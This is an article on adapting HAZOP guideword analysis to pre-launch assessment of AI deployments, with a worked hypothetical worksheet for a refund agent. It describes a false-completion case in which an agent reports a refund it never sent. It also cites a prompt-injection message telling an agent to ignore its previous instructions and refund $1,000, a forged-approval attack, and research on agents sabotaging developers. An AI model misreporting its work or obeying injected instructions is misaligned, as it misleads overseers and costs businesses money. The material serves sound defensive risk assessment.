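# Using HAZOP-style hazard analysis to assess AI deployments before launch

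## How HAZOP, structured what-if analysis and AI red teaming work

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of a design. The team divides the design into small parts and applies the same short list of guidewords, such as NO, MORE and REVERSE, to each part. They combine each guideword with something the part should do to form a question, such as what would happen if no liquid flowed through a pipe, if more flowed than planned, or if it flowed backwards. Chemical engineers have used this method since the 1960s. It is still an open question whether it would help companies assess AI systems before launch, and whether people without training in safety or machine learning could do some of the work.

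A company about to launch an AI system must work out what could go wrong before it has any experience running the system. A shop that wants a language model to answer its customers may know how the model scores on public tests, but not how it will behave with the shop's own customers, payment software and staff. Developers face a similar problem. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends outside human testers when no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience with the new system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

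The AI industry commonly tests its systems by red teaming, in which people or programs probe the running system and try to make it behave harmfully. A HAZOP would instead start from a written description of the system. No published trial appears to have compared the two methods on the same AI deployment, so any comparison has to rely on how each method works and on evidence from other industries.

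### A method for plants nobody had run before

HAZOP began at ICI (Imperial Chemical Industries), then a major British chemical company, when its plants were growing quickly and start-ups were going badly. In *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, Crawley (2018) recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that the company abandoned within six months of start-up. *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of ICI's former safety adviser, quotes the safety consultant Robin Turney as saying that the industry's rules dealt well enough with conventional hazards but could not cope with new processes and dramatic increases in scale.

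ICI already reviewed its designs, but it complained that the quality of a review depended too heavily on who was on the team, according to *HAZOP*, a guidance page on the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS Online. The company therefore asked its experts in method study, a discipline that improves work by questioning each step, to devise a formal technique and hand it over to the engineers.

The first recognisable HAZOP study examined the design of a phenol plant. Crawley dates it to 1964; Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, date the groundwork to 1963. Ken Gee, a production manager, assessed the plant using critical examination, a technique ICI managers at the time used to examine their own decisions. *Safety first* (2016), from the Society of Chemical Industry, records that three people met three days a week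 for four months, or roughly 150 person-days. According to Flavell-While's profile, they discovered many hazards and operating problems that nobody would otherwise have foreseen. This recollection comes from people who liked the method, and no second team reviewed the same design in the old way, but it explains why ICI continued to use the method.

The fully developed version was tested on a boiler plant in 1968. People outside ICI first learned it in 1974, when the chemical engineers' professional body began offering courses with ICI tutors. Shortly before, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England had killed 28 people, and the first course filled up. The Chemical Industries Association published the first industry guide in 1977. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016.

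ICI's motive is relevant to AI because the quality of an AI assessment may also depend on who takes part. It is less certain how much guidewords reduce that dependence. In the current edition of the standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the method still relies on specialists from several disciplines "who display intuition and good judgement", under a trained and experienced leader.

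### The procedure, step by step

A HAZOP team begins with a representation of the design. In a chemical plant this is usually a set of piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every pipe, valve and gauge. The facilitator, who leads the study, divides the system into nodes small enough to examine individually, such as a length of pipe, a vessel, a pump or one operating instruction. Nodes should be smaller where the system is complex or the possible consequences are serious. According to *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), by the process safety consultancy Primatech, the international standard calls a node a "part" and a parameter a "property". IEC chose these broader words so that other industries could use the method. Its examples of parts include steps in a procedure, signals in a control system and clauses in a contract.

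For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is what the node should do and within what limits. Without those limits, the guide word MORE means little.

The team then combines a parameter of the node, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guideword to form a deviation. For example, MORE and temperature give "temperature too high". The standard's basic guidewords concern amounts and kinds, and a second group concerns timing and order. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists eleven guidewords, adapted from the standard's 2001 edition.

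| Guideword | Meaning | Example, for fuel pumped into a tank |
|---|---|---|
| NO (or NONE) | No part of the intention happens, and nothing happens in its place | The pump runs but no fuel arrives |
| MORE | A quantitative increase | Fuel arrives faster than planned |
| LESS | A quantitative decrease | Fuel only trickles in |
| AS WELL AS | The whole intention happens, with something in addition | Water arrives with the fuel |
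| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | One ingredient of a blended fuel is missing |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite of the intention happens | Fuel runs back towards the tanker |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different replaces the intention completely | A different liquid goes into the tank |
| EARLY | Something happens too soon by the clock | Pumping starts ahead of the agreed hour |
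| LATE | Something happens too late by the clock | Pumping stops several minutes late |
| BEFORE | Something happens too soon in the sequence | The crew uncouples the hose before closing the valve |
| AFTER | Something happens too late in the sequence | The crew checks the free space in the tank after starting the pump |

Not every pairing of guideword and parameter makes sense (a temperature has no obvious REVERSE), and facilitators normally remove the meaningless ones beforehand. Crawley complains that teams in the 1980s tended to apply every guideword to every parameter. Even a sensible selection grows quickly, because the number of guidewords is multiplied by the number of items they apply to. Guiochet gives the example of a robot with fifteen uses, one of which is helping frail patients to stand up. That use alone has nine conditions that must hold and six applicable guidewords, which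 gives 54 possible deviations.

For every credible deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow, then identifies the safeguards already in place. Haugen and Rausand distinguish safeguards that detect a deviation, such as an alarm, from those that compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating or relieve the system of it, as a pressure valve does. This distinction matters because a node may have several alarms but nothing that acts on them. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action and the person responsible for it. The aim is to give recommendations to the people who own the design, not to redesign the plant in the meeting.

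The team then repeats this for each remaining guideword, then for the next parameter, until it has covered every node. A secretary records each result in a worksheet with columns for guideword, deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. Haugen and Rausand advise limiting sessions to two hours and choosing a leader who has no responsibility for the design. They also recommend examining each node in every mode of operation, including normal operation, start-up and emergency shutdown.

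### Fuel into a tank

ASEMS Online works through a small example in which a pump moves fuel through a hose from a tanker to a tank on another ship. The node is the hose connection with its pump, filter and hand-operated valves. The intent is to transfer fuel at 500 litres a minute, with the pump's outlet no more than 3 bar above atmospheric pressure. The receiving tank holds 20 cubic metres, so an empty one fills in 40 minutes.

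The first deviation is NO flow. One cause is a valve left closed on the pump's inlet. The pump then runs dry, which could damage it and cause a fuel leak into the sea, and a fire if the fuel ignites. The safeguards are the operators' training and a stop button beside the pump, and the recommendation is a device that shuts the pump off when it runs dry. If the outlet valve is closed instead, the pump pushes against a shut line and overheats, and the recommendation is a checklist of valve positions. A blocked filter could also stop the flow, but the worksheet lists no new action for it because the delivered fuel is clean and a blockage is unlikely.

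Considering REVERSE flow shows that fuel can siphon back and spill on the deck when the crew disconnects the hose, which a reader of the drawing might well miss. The existing safeguard is that an operator closes a valve first. The recommendation is a non-return valve, which works even when the operator forgets.

The worksheet lists a ruptured hose under MORE flow. The hoses can take 7 bar and the pump gives 3 at most, so the existing margin is good, and the actions concern spill response and fire-fighting equipment. Haugen and Rausand list a burst pipe among the causes of NO flow. Both are right, depending on which point along the line is being considered. Guidewords are meant to help people think of an event, and it matters little which one does. Crawley notes that some problems turn up twice, under different pairings.

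The worksheet doesn't include overfilling the tank, although 40 minutes is not long, because the example covers only flow. A full study would identify overfilling when it combined the guideword MORE with the tank's level. A team that never chose level as a parameter could miss it, even if they used every guideword.

### Two relatives: SWIFT and FMEA

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a faster relative of HAZOP. ASEMS Online's *SWIFT* describes a team that looks at a whole system or subsystem at once and brainstorms questions beginning with "what if" or "how could", one broad category at a time: outside influences, human error, maintenance, loss of utilities and emergencies. When ideas run out, the leader brings out a checklist to catch what the brainstorming missed. Four to eight people take part, and the leader may join the discussion, which a HAZOP leader should not do. For the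 same fuel transfer, the sample SWIFT sheet includes three events that the HAZOP sample does not: a collision in heavy seas, an emergency manoeuvre with the hose still attached, and an operator who connects the hose to the wrong tank and overfills it. Both samples are short teaching examples, so the difference proves little about how the methods perform, but it illustrates how looking at the whole system brings in the weather and the other ship. Gaps in a SWIFT are harder for a reviewer to find, because it has no equivalent of the grid of pairings behind a HAZOP worksheet, where an empty cell is visible.

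Failure mode and effects analysis, FMEA, starts from components. ASEMS Online's *FMEA/FMECA* traces it to a US military procedure of 1949. The analyst takes each component in turn and asks how it can fail, why, with what effect on the whole system, how seriously, how anyone would notice, and what protects against an accident. In a ship's ballast system, for instance, a blocked sea inlet means that the tanks do not fill and the ship loses stability. One person can do this alone, and it suits mechanical and electrical equipment. It copes less well with procedures, human actions and failures that coincide. HAZOP starts from what ought to happen at a node, and so it arrives easily at the inlet valve in the fuel example, which is in perfect order and merely shut. (A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis or STPA, starts from control actions and feedback.)

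This difference is likely to matter for AI, because a language model can give a harmful answer even when no component has failed in the ordinary sense.

### What red teaming means for AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. American military simulations during the Cold War also used red for the Soviet side. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency set up red teams that imitated attackers to test classified computer systems.

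Majumdar and colleagues offer a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. This closely follows a 2023 US executive order, which added that dedicated teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods. Majumdar and colleagues report no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. They want to restore an older, wider meaning, in which a red team challenges a project's assumptions from its inception. A HAZOP would almost count as red teaming in that sense. But they concede that current practice concentrates on finding flaws in finished models, and companies usually use the term to mean this testing of a running system.

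Ahmad and colleagues describe the steps of such a campaign. The developer chooses testers to match the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the system they will get, gives them an interface and instructions, and turns their reports into findings and repeatable tests. People write the prompts in manual red teaming, while in automated red teaming another AI model or a set of templates generates them, and a classifier may grade the replies. The two methods combine well because people can find a weakness with a few prompts and software can then produce thousands of variations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers.

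### A model and a deployment

Red teamers may test a model by itself or inside a product, and the results can differ. Ahmad and colleagues define a model as the algorithm trained on data, and a system as one or more models together with the data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces around them. A deployment is a system in one particular use, so it also includes the users, the staff who handle complaints or approve exceptions, and the rules they work under.

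Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a language model that could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records in a hospital. Testing the model alone produces the same result for both uses, even though an invented detail is harmless in a story and may be dangerous in a medical record. They add that weaknesses found in a model may not carry over to the finished product, where input filters and other software can prevent people from exploiting them. Testers who look only at the model will also miss weaknesses in the databases and tools connected to it.

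Timing is a problem for assessments before launch. Early versions of a model, without safety measures, show what it can do but do not behave like the product. Later versions come closer, but according to Ahmad and colleagues, only the released system fully represents the safety profile in production, including the enforcement of policies and the response to misuse. By then, users already have access to it. A company can narrow the gap with a realistic trial environment, but some conditions of the deployment, such as how tired staff treat the two-hundredth request for approval, will still be missing on the day of the test.

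A team can reason about those staff beforehand if somebody has described their task. A guideword study examines a description of the system, while red teamers observe the system running. Primatech quotes IEC as saying that a HAZOP "can only consider those parts that appear on the design representation". The 2016 edition suggests a partial remedy, with extra prompts about matters such as access and maintenance and a final common-sense check, but the team will often miss a tool or habit that nobody wrote down. Red teamers may come across it if it is present in what they test.

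Red teamers testing the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model would sometimes unintentionally answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. A guideword team might have foreseen this. If the design intent were "replies in the assigned voice", the guideword OTHER THAN would give "replies in some other voice", and someone might have asked whose voice. The team could then have considered who would be harmed and what safeguard would catch it. But it could not have learned from any description of the model that this actually happened.

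## The case for guideword analysis of AI deployments

The first argument for a guideword study is that many harms arise from what a company connects to a model and how people use it. A team can examine those arrangements on paper, using a fixed list of questions, before anything exists to test. It can also keep a record of what it considered and draw on people who know the work. Engineers have developed these arguments for camera software, robots and a factory vehicle, but very little of the published work concerns language models.

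### Harm without a broken part

Guiochet gives an example from the robot that helps frail patients stand up. Before the robot starts, its battery should hold enough charge for the patient to stand and later sit down again. Applying the guideword NO to this condition means considering what happens if the robot begins lifting without enough charge. It stops halfway and the patient loses balance, probably falling back onto the seat. This can happen without any part failing, for example if the designers specified the wrong amount of charge. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand and relying on the lower end of the battery estimate.

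General-purpose AI has the same problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots working beside people. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about the risk of such an agent secretly working against its developers. RobotCorp could not simply adopt it, because the harms RobotCorp faced would be physical and might occur years after the agent wrote the code. RobotCorp also had to consider ordinary programming mistakes as well as sabotage, and its threshold for unacceptable harm was $10 million, a hundredth of the figure assumed for DeepMind.

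An assessment therefore has to cover the deployment as well as the model. Advocates of STPA would agree, so the case for guidewords depends on what their fixed list of questions adds.

### What the fixed list adds

The best evidence comes from computer vision, software that interprets images. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues complained that programs with high scores on public benchmarks often did poorly in the real world, and that hardly anyone examined the benchmarks themselves. They used guidewords to work out what a good set of test images should contain.

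They divided the path from scene to program into seven parts, including the light sources, the medium the light passes through, the objects and the camera's electronics. They described these parts with 52 parameters and applied 17 guidewords to each parameter, seven of them standard and ten added for space and time. The resulting 884 combinations yielded 947 entries, since one combination can have several meanings. The entries include a flash that fires after the exposure ends (AFTER) and a light source that casts a shadow (REVERSE). The study took nine experts a year, according to an article by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*.

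They then checked the list against real programs, which is unusual in this literature. They marked the listed hazards in standard test images for stereo vision, in which a program estimates distance from two cameras, and ran six programs on the images. The programs did worse at the marked hazards than on average. In a follow-up with five datasets and nine programs, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) again found that the frames containing hazards tended to be the difficult ones, and listed test cases that the datasets still lacked.

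The guideword study identified real difficulties, including some that the standard tests missed, but it is unclear how much the guidewords contributed. The experts already knew a great deal about what causes problems for cameras, and no comparison group drew up a list without guidewords. Zendel and colleagues believed that the combinations led them to ideas they would otherwise have struggled to find, which is plausible but only their impression. Few product teams could spend a year on such a study, but they can use the published checklist without repeating this one.

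### Starting before there is anything to test

Red teamers need a running system, but a HAZOP study can begin before there is one. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP over FMEA and over fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes, partly because HAZOP works when people know little about a system. Guiochet wanted a method engineers could use from the start of a robot project. An early study can still influence basic decisions, such as whether an AI agent may delete customer records itself or must ask a member of staff to do it. After launch, such a decision may be harder to change because other software and people's routines may depend on it.

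Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML (2016), keeps the standard guidewords but changes what they apply to. The analyst first describes a robot's intended use in UML, the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software designs. One diagram shows the tasks and their conditions, another shows the messages that pass between person and robot, and a third shows the robot's operating modes. A message can be a button press, a spoken command or a push on the handles. Messages can go to the wrong recipient (OTHER THAN), arrive too soon (EARLY) or come in the opposite order (REVERSE). An AI agent's requests to other software also have senders, recipients, contents and an order, so the method would probably work for agents with little change.

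Guideword analysis was manageable in three robot projects. In each, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and experts in robotics and other fields then checked the results. For a factory robot that carries boxes of parts, the analyst considered 2,520 deviations of tasks and messages. Only 152 had a meaningful interpretation, 86 led to a recommendation, and the final list contained 28 hazards.

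Guiochet also compared the results for the walking-aid robot with those of a preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts had named six hazards. HAZOP-UML found all six and ten more. One of the new hazards, easy to recognize once named, was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

This is the closest these studies come to a comparison, and it favours guidewords. But Guiochet does not report how long the workshop lasted, or whether the analyst had seen its list. He also gives much of the credit to the diagrams, because they covered every scenario of use. A careful description of who does what might have revealed the emergency problem without any guidewords.

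### The record and the people

Every row of a HAZOP-UML worksheet is numbered. The low-battery row leads to a numbered hazard, the patient's fall, and to a numbered recommendation about power consumption. When the design changes, the analyst can find the affected rows and revise them. The analyst also lists every assumption so that experts can confirm or correct it. Red teamers can log every prompt they try, but they have no equivalent grid for checking what they left out.

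Barrett and colleagues would use guidewords to find gaps in the decision-maker's understanding of such a record. At RobotCorp, the person who decides whether to go ahead with the coding agent would have 90 minutes, without help from software, to apply six guidewords to the description of the system and its surroundings: No, Partial, Wrong Level, Deferred, Assumed and As-If. To pass, they must raise at least two doubts that are not already on record and that an expert judges credible. The test is sensible because someone who merely finds a safety document convincing would probably fail it. However, Barrett and colleagues have only designed the test, and nobody has taken it yet.

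The robot projects provide some support for involving people who know the work. Guiochet kept the diagrams simple enough for doctors and mechanical engineers to discuss, and doctors from the participating hospitals checked them. Engineers from several fields learned the method in a few days. But trained analysts filled in the worksheets, and Guiochet warns that turning the rows into a clear list of hazards requires considerable expertise. The projects therefore support using doctors as sources and reviewers, but they don't show that doctors could carry out the analysis themselves.

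### Adding levels and adding words

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) decided that machine learning required larger changes to HAZOP. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, they divided a system into three levels and studied each separately. Their example was an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock.

At the level of the whole system, NO action means the vehicle drifts with the current into an unsafe area. One cause is a camera that sends no data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. The next level covers model development, where wrongly labelled images reduce accuracy and an attacker might contaminate the training data. At the lowest level, the analysts look for faults in the neural network itself, such as a layer whose settings discard part of the image.

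Studying the lower levels can reveal causes that a study of the finished vehicle would miss. Most companies that deploy AI today could not do this, because they rent a model from another company and cannot inspect its training data or layers. Even the developer of a large language model could not write a useful design intent for its fortieth layer. Only the top level applies to most deployments, and at that level Qi and colleagues largely followed ordinary HAZOP. They used the vehicle as an illustration and did not compare their method with another.

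In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) argues that HAZOP, which engineers designed for predictable systems, fails to capture risks such as dependence on training data. Chambers keeps the usual worksheet and adds guidewords such as Misinterpretation, Overconfidence and Drift. Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE funded the work, but the views are Chambers's own and not necessarily HSE policy.

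The example is a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. It steers by cameras and laser sensors, with no guide wires, and must avoid people, pallets and other vehicles. In one row of the worksheet, the node is path planning, the parameter is the model's confidence and the guideword is Overconfidence. The deviation is that the model overestimates the vehicle's chance of clearing an obstacle, so the vehicle attempts a risky manoeuvre. The causes are that nobody properly validated the confidence scores and that the model does not quantify its uncertainty. The vehicle could then hit a person or damage goods. The existing safeguards are a human supervisor and a limit on where the vehicle may drive. Chambers recommends building uncertainty estimates into the path planning, along with tools that explain the confidence scores. That seems right, since the vehicle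 can still hit something within its permitted area and a supervisor may be too slow to stop it.

Another row applies the guideword Drift to the state of the algorithm in the control system. The vehicle performs worse over time until it moves erratically. The causes are a changing environment, ageing equipment and "concept drift", where patterns the model learned no longer hold. The consequences range from wasted energy to minor collisions. Periodic software updates and performance monitoring are already in place, and Chambers recommends adding software that detects drift as it happens and controls that adapt to it.

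Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual and the adapted methods an initial step. The presentation doesn't report a second team assessing the same vehicle, or any check of the worksheet against accidents or tests. It concludes that most of the AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms, but this is not very informative because the assessment left out hardware faults. This and the other adaptations show that engineers can apply guidewords to a system with learned parts, but not that guidewords find more hazards than another method would with the same people and time.

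### Whether AI needs its own guidewords

A team that chooses its parameters well doesn't need either of the words in those rows. Suppose the parameter is "stated confidence" and the intent is that when the planner assigns 95 per cent confidence to a path being clear, the path is clear 95 times in 100. MORE then gives overconfidence. LESS gives a vehicle that keeps stopping for no good reason, which could lead impatient workers to override it. The word Overconfidence covers only the first of these.

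Drift needs more than one guideword because it combines several problems. LESS, applied to the share of obstacles the vehicle detects, describes the decline in performance. OTHER THAN, applied to the factory layout, describes the changed environment. LATE, applied to the retraining of the model, describes an update that comes too long after the change. Analysts can break down other added words in the same way.

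| Added guideword | Standard version | What else the standard words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation (Chambers): the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space | OTHER THAN, applied to what the vehicle detects | AS WELL AS: it detects an obstacle that does not exist |
| Overconfidence (Chambers) | MORE, applied to stated confidence | LESS: it stops when the path is clear |
| Drift (Chambers) | LESS, applied to the share of obstacles detected | A sudden fall as well as a slow one |
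| Incomplete (Qi and colleagues) | PART OF, applied to the data | Nothing further |
| Perturbed (Qi and colleagues): an attacker alters the data | OTHER THAN, applied to the data | Accidental corruption |

A guideword that names a cause gives the team an explanation before it has looked for one. In Chambers's row, concept drift appears among the causes of Drift, which is nearly circular. If the team began with "the vehicle detects fewer obstacles than it should", it might also think of a dirty lens or a faulty software update. The row lists updates only as a safeguard, but a bad update could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Guidewords taken from known failures also tend to lead the team back to those failures, whereas the standard words are vague enough to suggest new ones. And every extra guideword lengthens the study, which is why Zendel and colleagues thought it essential to avoid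 redundant ones.

Chambers's approach still has an advantage. A team of production engineers may never think of "stated confidence" as a parameter, and then they have nothing to apply MORE to. The word Overconfidence would at least prompt them to consider it. Guiochet similarly points out that a whole HAZOP study relies on the choice of parameters. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guidewords is also quite subjective, as different experts may use different words to reach the same cause.

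A prepared list of parameters looks like the best place to include knowledge of AI. Such a list might include stated confidence, accuracy for each type of object and time since the last update. The new guidewords could then serve as a checklist at the end, as in a SWIFT. There is no reason to forbid new guidewords altogether, and a reasonable test for one is whether it describes a kind of deviation without explaining it. One of Zendel's additions for space and time does this for effects that recur at regular intervals, such as a flickering light. The standard words also have a weakness here, because developers rarely describe a language model's intended behaviour exactly enough for MORE and LESS to mean much.

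### Why a review for AI companies left HAZOP out

Not everyone who has looked at HAZOP for AI recommends it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten. STPA was among them, but HAZOP and SWIFT were not. (*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) does include HAZOP in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models, but a place in a catalogue is weak evidence that a method works.)

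Koessler and Schuett describe HAZOP as a traditional technique for hardware reliability. That description fits FMEA better, since the closed valve in the fuel example was not a hardware failure. They also prefer the fishbone method, in which a team works back from an unwanted event through categories of causes, because it gives people more freedom than a fixed set of guidewords. Advocates of HAZOP want less freedom so that the team has to consider things it would otherwise skip. The fishbone method also requires somebody to have already thought of the unwanted event.

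Koessler and Schuett's remaining and more serious objection is that HAZOP may be too simple for catastrophes that arise from interactions between many technical, economic and political events. They were concerned with harms on the scale of several million deaths, and applying guidewords to one company's deployment would contribute little to assessing those. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer goes further in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and writes that traditional risk assessment methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI.

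A HAZOP can also miss interactions within a single factory, because the team normally considers one deviation at a time. If a collision required a worn sensor, a new floor layout and a distracted supervisor together, the team might record each in a different row and never connect them. Chambers's analysis of the vehicle's safeguards, which used a different method, raises a similar problem. The software that should detect the vehicle's errors may have been trained on similar data to the software that makes them, so both could fail in the same situation. A worksheet that lists them as separate safeguards would then overstate the vehicle's safety.

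## A worked guideword study of an AI refund agent

The published studies deal mainly with cameras, robots and vehicles, so this section uses a hypothetical example to show how guidewords might work on a language-model agent. In the example, a British online shop that sells household goods and takes payment by card wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and the shop's returns policy, and either pays a refund or passes the case to staff. The shop, its rules and its worksheet are invented, but the law and the behaviour of payment software are real.

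The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) also uses refunds as an example. The authority, which enforces UK consumer law, holds a business responsible for its agent's actions just as it does for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

### The nodes and their design intent

| Node | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Message intake | Identify the customer, the order and the request |
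| Order lookup | Retrieve that customer's order, with prices, dates and earlier refunds |
| Policy retrieval | Find the rules that apply to the order |
| Decision | Approve an amount, refuse, or choose to involve staff |
| Payment | Pay the approved refund |
| Hand-over to staff | Give the case to a person who can settle it |

These descriptions are too loose to apply guidewords to, so the team writes a measurable intent for each node. For payment, the intent might be "Within one working day of approval, pay the approved amount, up to £100, once per order, to the card the customer used."

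The shop chose the £100 limit itself, but the rule about refunding the original card comes from the law. When a customer cancels an online order, *The Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013* require the shop to refund them within 14 days, using the same means of payment unless the customer expressly agrees to another. The shop allows itself only one working day after approval because banks are slow. Customers see the money about five to ten business days after the shop sends it, according to *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from the large payment company Stripe.

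The "once per order" limit is wrong, or at least incomplete, because a customer who buys two lamps and returns them a week apart is owed two refunds. Anyone who has worked on the returns desk would probably notice this before the team applied any guidewords. The team keeps the limit for the agent and sends second refunds to staff.

The intent for the hand-over node is to pass three kinds of case to a trained member of staff within an hour: requests above £100, second refunds on an order, and cases the agent has failed to settle after three attempts. The hand-over note must include the order, the customer's own words and the state of any payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends similar triggers, namely repeated failure and high-risk actions such as large refunds.

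The shop already has some safeguards. Its software rejects any refund above £100 and any second refund that staff have not approved. The payment provider, like Stripe, returns money only to the original payment method and never refunds more in total than the customer paid. A supervisor reads 20 conversations a week.

### Choosing the questions

The team picks four parameters for the payment node and combines each with eleven guidewords, which gives 44 pairs. Removing the meaningless pairs, such as EARLY applied to an amount, leaves fifteen.

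| Parameter | Guidewords kept |
|---|---|
| Amount | MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE, OTHER THAN |
| Number of payments | NO, MORE |
| Destination | NO, AS WELL AS, OTHER THAN |
| Timing | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER |

The parameters for the hand-over node are the choice of cases, the number of cases, the contents of the note and the timing. The worksheet below has seven rows for payment and three for hand-over. The last column gives the person or method needed to complete each row.

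| Row | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment, NO payment: the agent reports a refund that it never sent | The model writes the message without using the refund tool | The customer waits for nothing and the shop may miss the legal deadline | Weekly reading of conversations, which look normal | Generate confirmations from the payment record | Testing |
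| 2 | Payment, MORE payments: the customer gets the same refund twice | A network fault loses the provider's reply, so the software repeats the request | The shop overpays | A label on each request that identifies repeats | Check that the label reaches the provider | Engineer |
| 3 | Payment, MORE money: a full refund for a small scratch | The customer pastes in a forged note from a manager | The shop loses up to £100 an order, many times over if the trick spreads | £100 limit | Accept approvals only from the staff system | Testing |
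| 4 | Payment, PART OF the amount: the refund leaves out the delivery charge | The policy page mentions only the price of the goods | A customer who cancels gets less than the law requires | None | Correct the policy page | Shop employee |
| 5 | Payment, LESS money: 20p instead of £20 | The software sends pounds where the provider expects pence | The customer complains | Routine software tests | None | Engineer |
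| 6 | Payment, OTHER THAN the right card: a stranger gets the money | The customer mistypes the order number | The shop pays the wrong person | Payment only to the order's original card, which is no help here | Check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer | Engineer |
| 7 | Payment, LATE: the refund misses the 14-day limit | The shop counts from the parcel's arrival, although the customer sent proof of posting earlier | The shop breaks the law | None | Count from whichever came first | Shop employee |
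| 8 | Hand-over, NO hand-over: the agent refunds a kettle that gave someone an electric shock, then closes the case | The hand-over rules cover only money and failed attempts | Other customers keep using dangerous kettles | None | Send every report of injury or danger to staff | Shop employee |
| 9 | Hand-over, MORE cases: 200 a day instead of 40 | Customers return Christmas presents | Staff approve large refunds without reading them | Staff approval, which is the thing that fails | Add staff in January and measure their errors | Shop employee, then testing |
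| 10 | Hand-over, OTHER THAN the true payment state: the note describes a completed refund as failed | A network fault loses the provider's reply at the payment node | Staff pay again by hand | None | Make staff check the provider's record first | Engineer |

### Hazards from software, customers and connections

The model makes no error in row 2. The agent approves £20 on an £80 order and the provider pays, but its reply gets lost. The shop's record still shows no refund, so its once-per-order check lets the second request through. Programmers guard against this with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the provider recognise a repeated request. Fungies' *Refund order payment*, a developer guide, warns that repeating a partial refund without such a key can pay the customer twice.

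The key may not work even when the design includes it. The documentation of Ferro, a software framework, describes a refund function that accepts a key but relies on another component that doesn't forward the key to Stripe. A team working from a diagram would list the key as a safeguard, while an engineer who had read the documentation would know that it had no effect.

Row 3 involves a hostile customer. OpenAI's guide illustrates this kind of attack with a message instructing the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account. The attempt would fail at this shop even if the model complied, because the amount exceeds the software's limit per order. A forged note requesting £80 back on an £80 lamp would get past that limit. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from making ten orders and claiming a refund on each, so the team would probably add a limit per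 customer.

The problem in row 10 arises between two nodes. The payment node has paid the right amount and the hand-over node has passed on the information it received, but together they lead a member of staff to pay again. A team that reviewed payment on Monday and hand-over on Wednesday could easily miss the connection. In *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming* (2024), Bridges and Massello recommend that the secretary link a consequence in one node to a cause in another. They estimate that fewer than one in ten leaders and scribes do so.

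The kettle case is probably the most serious hazard in the table. The agent pays the correct £25 to the right person on time, but nobody who could withdraw the kettle from sale hears about the shock. The team finds this hazard only because it applies the guideword NO to the choice of cases. If the parameters had all concerned money, the team might have missed it.

Real incidents also vary in their causes. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in language-model applications, attributes 76 per cent of incidents to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to intentional abuse and 9 per cent to technical flaws. These proportions are a reason to take rows 1 and 3 seriously, but not to skip the others. A shop that overpays by £20 because of a network fault has little reason to publicise it, so such faults may be underrepresented in a collection like this. Rows 4, 7 and 8 come from the shop's own rules,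 which do not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

### The remaining pairs

The other eight pairs for the payment node would take less time. REVERSE would mean charging the customer instead of paying, and the team can dismiss it because the agent has no tool for taking payments. OTHER THAN, applied to the amount, would mean paying in the wrong currency, but the shop sells only in pounds. The two AS WELL AS pairs would mean adding a goodwill payment or store credit to the refund. The agent cannot issue either, but it might promise one, so the team should cover such promises in the intent of the decision node.

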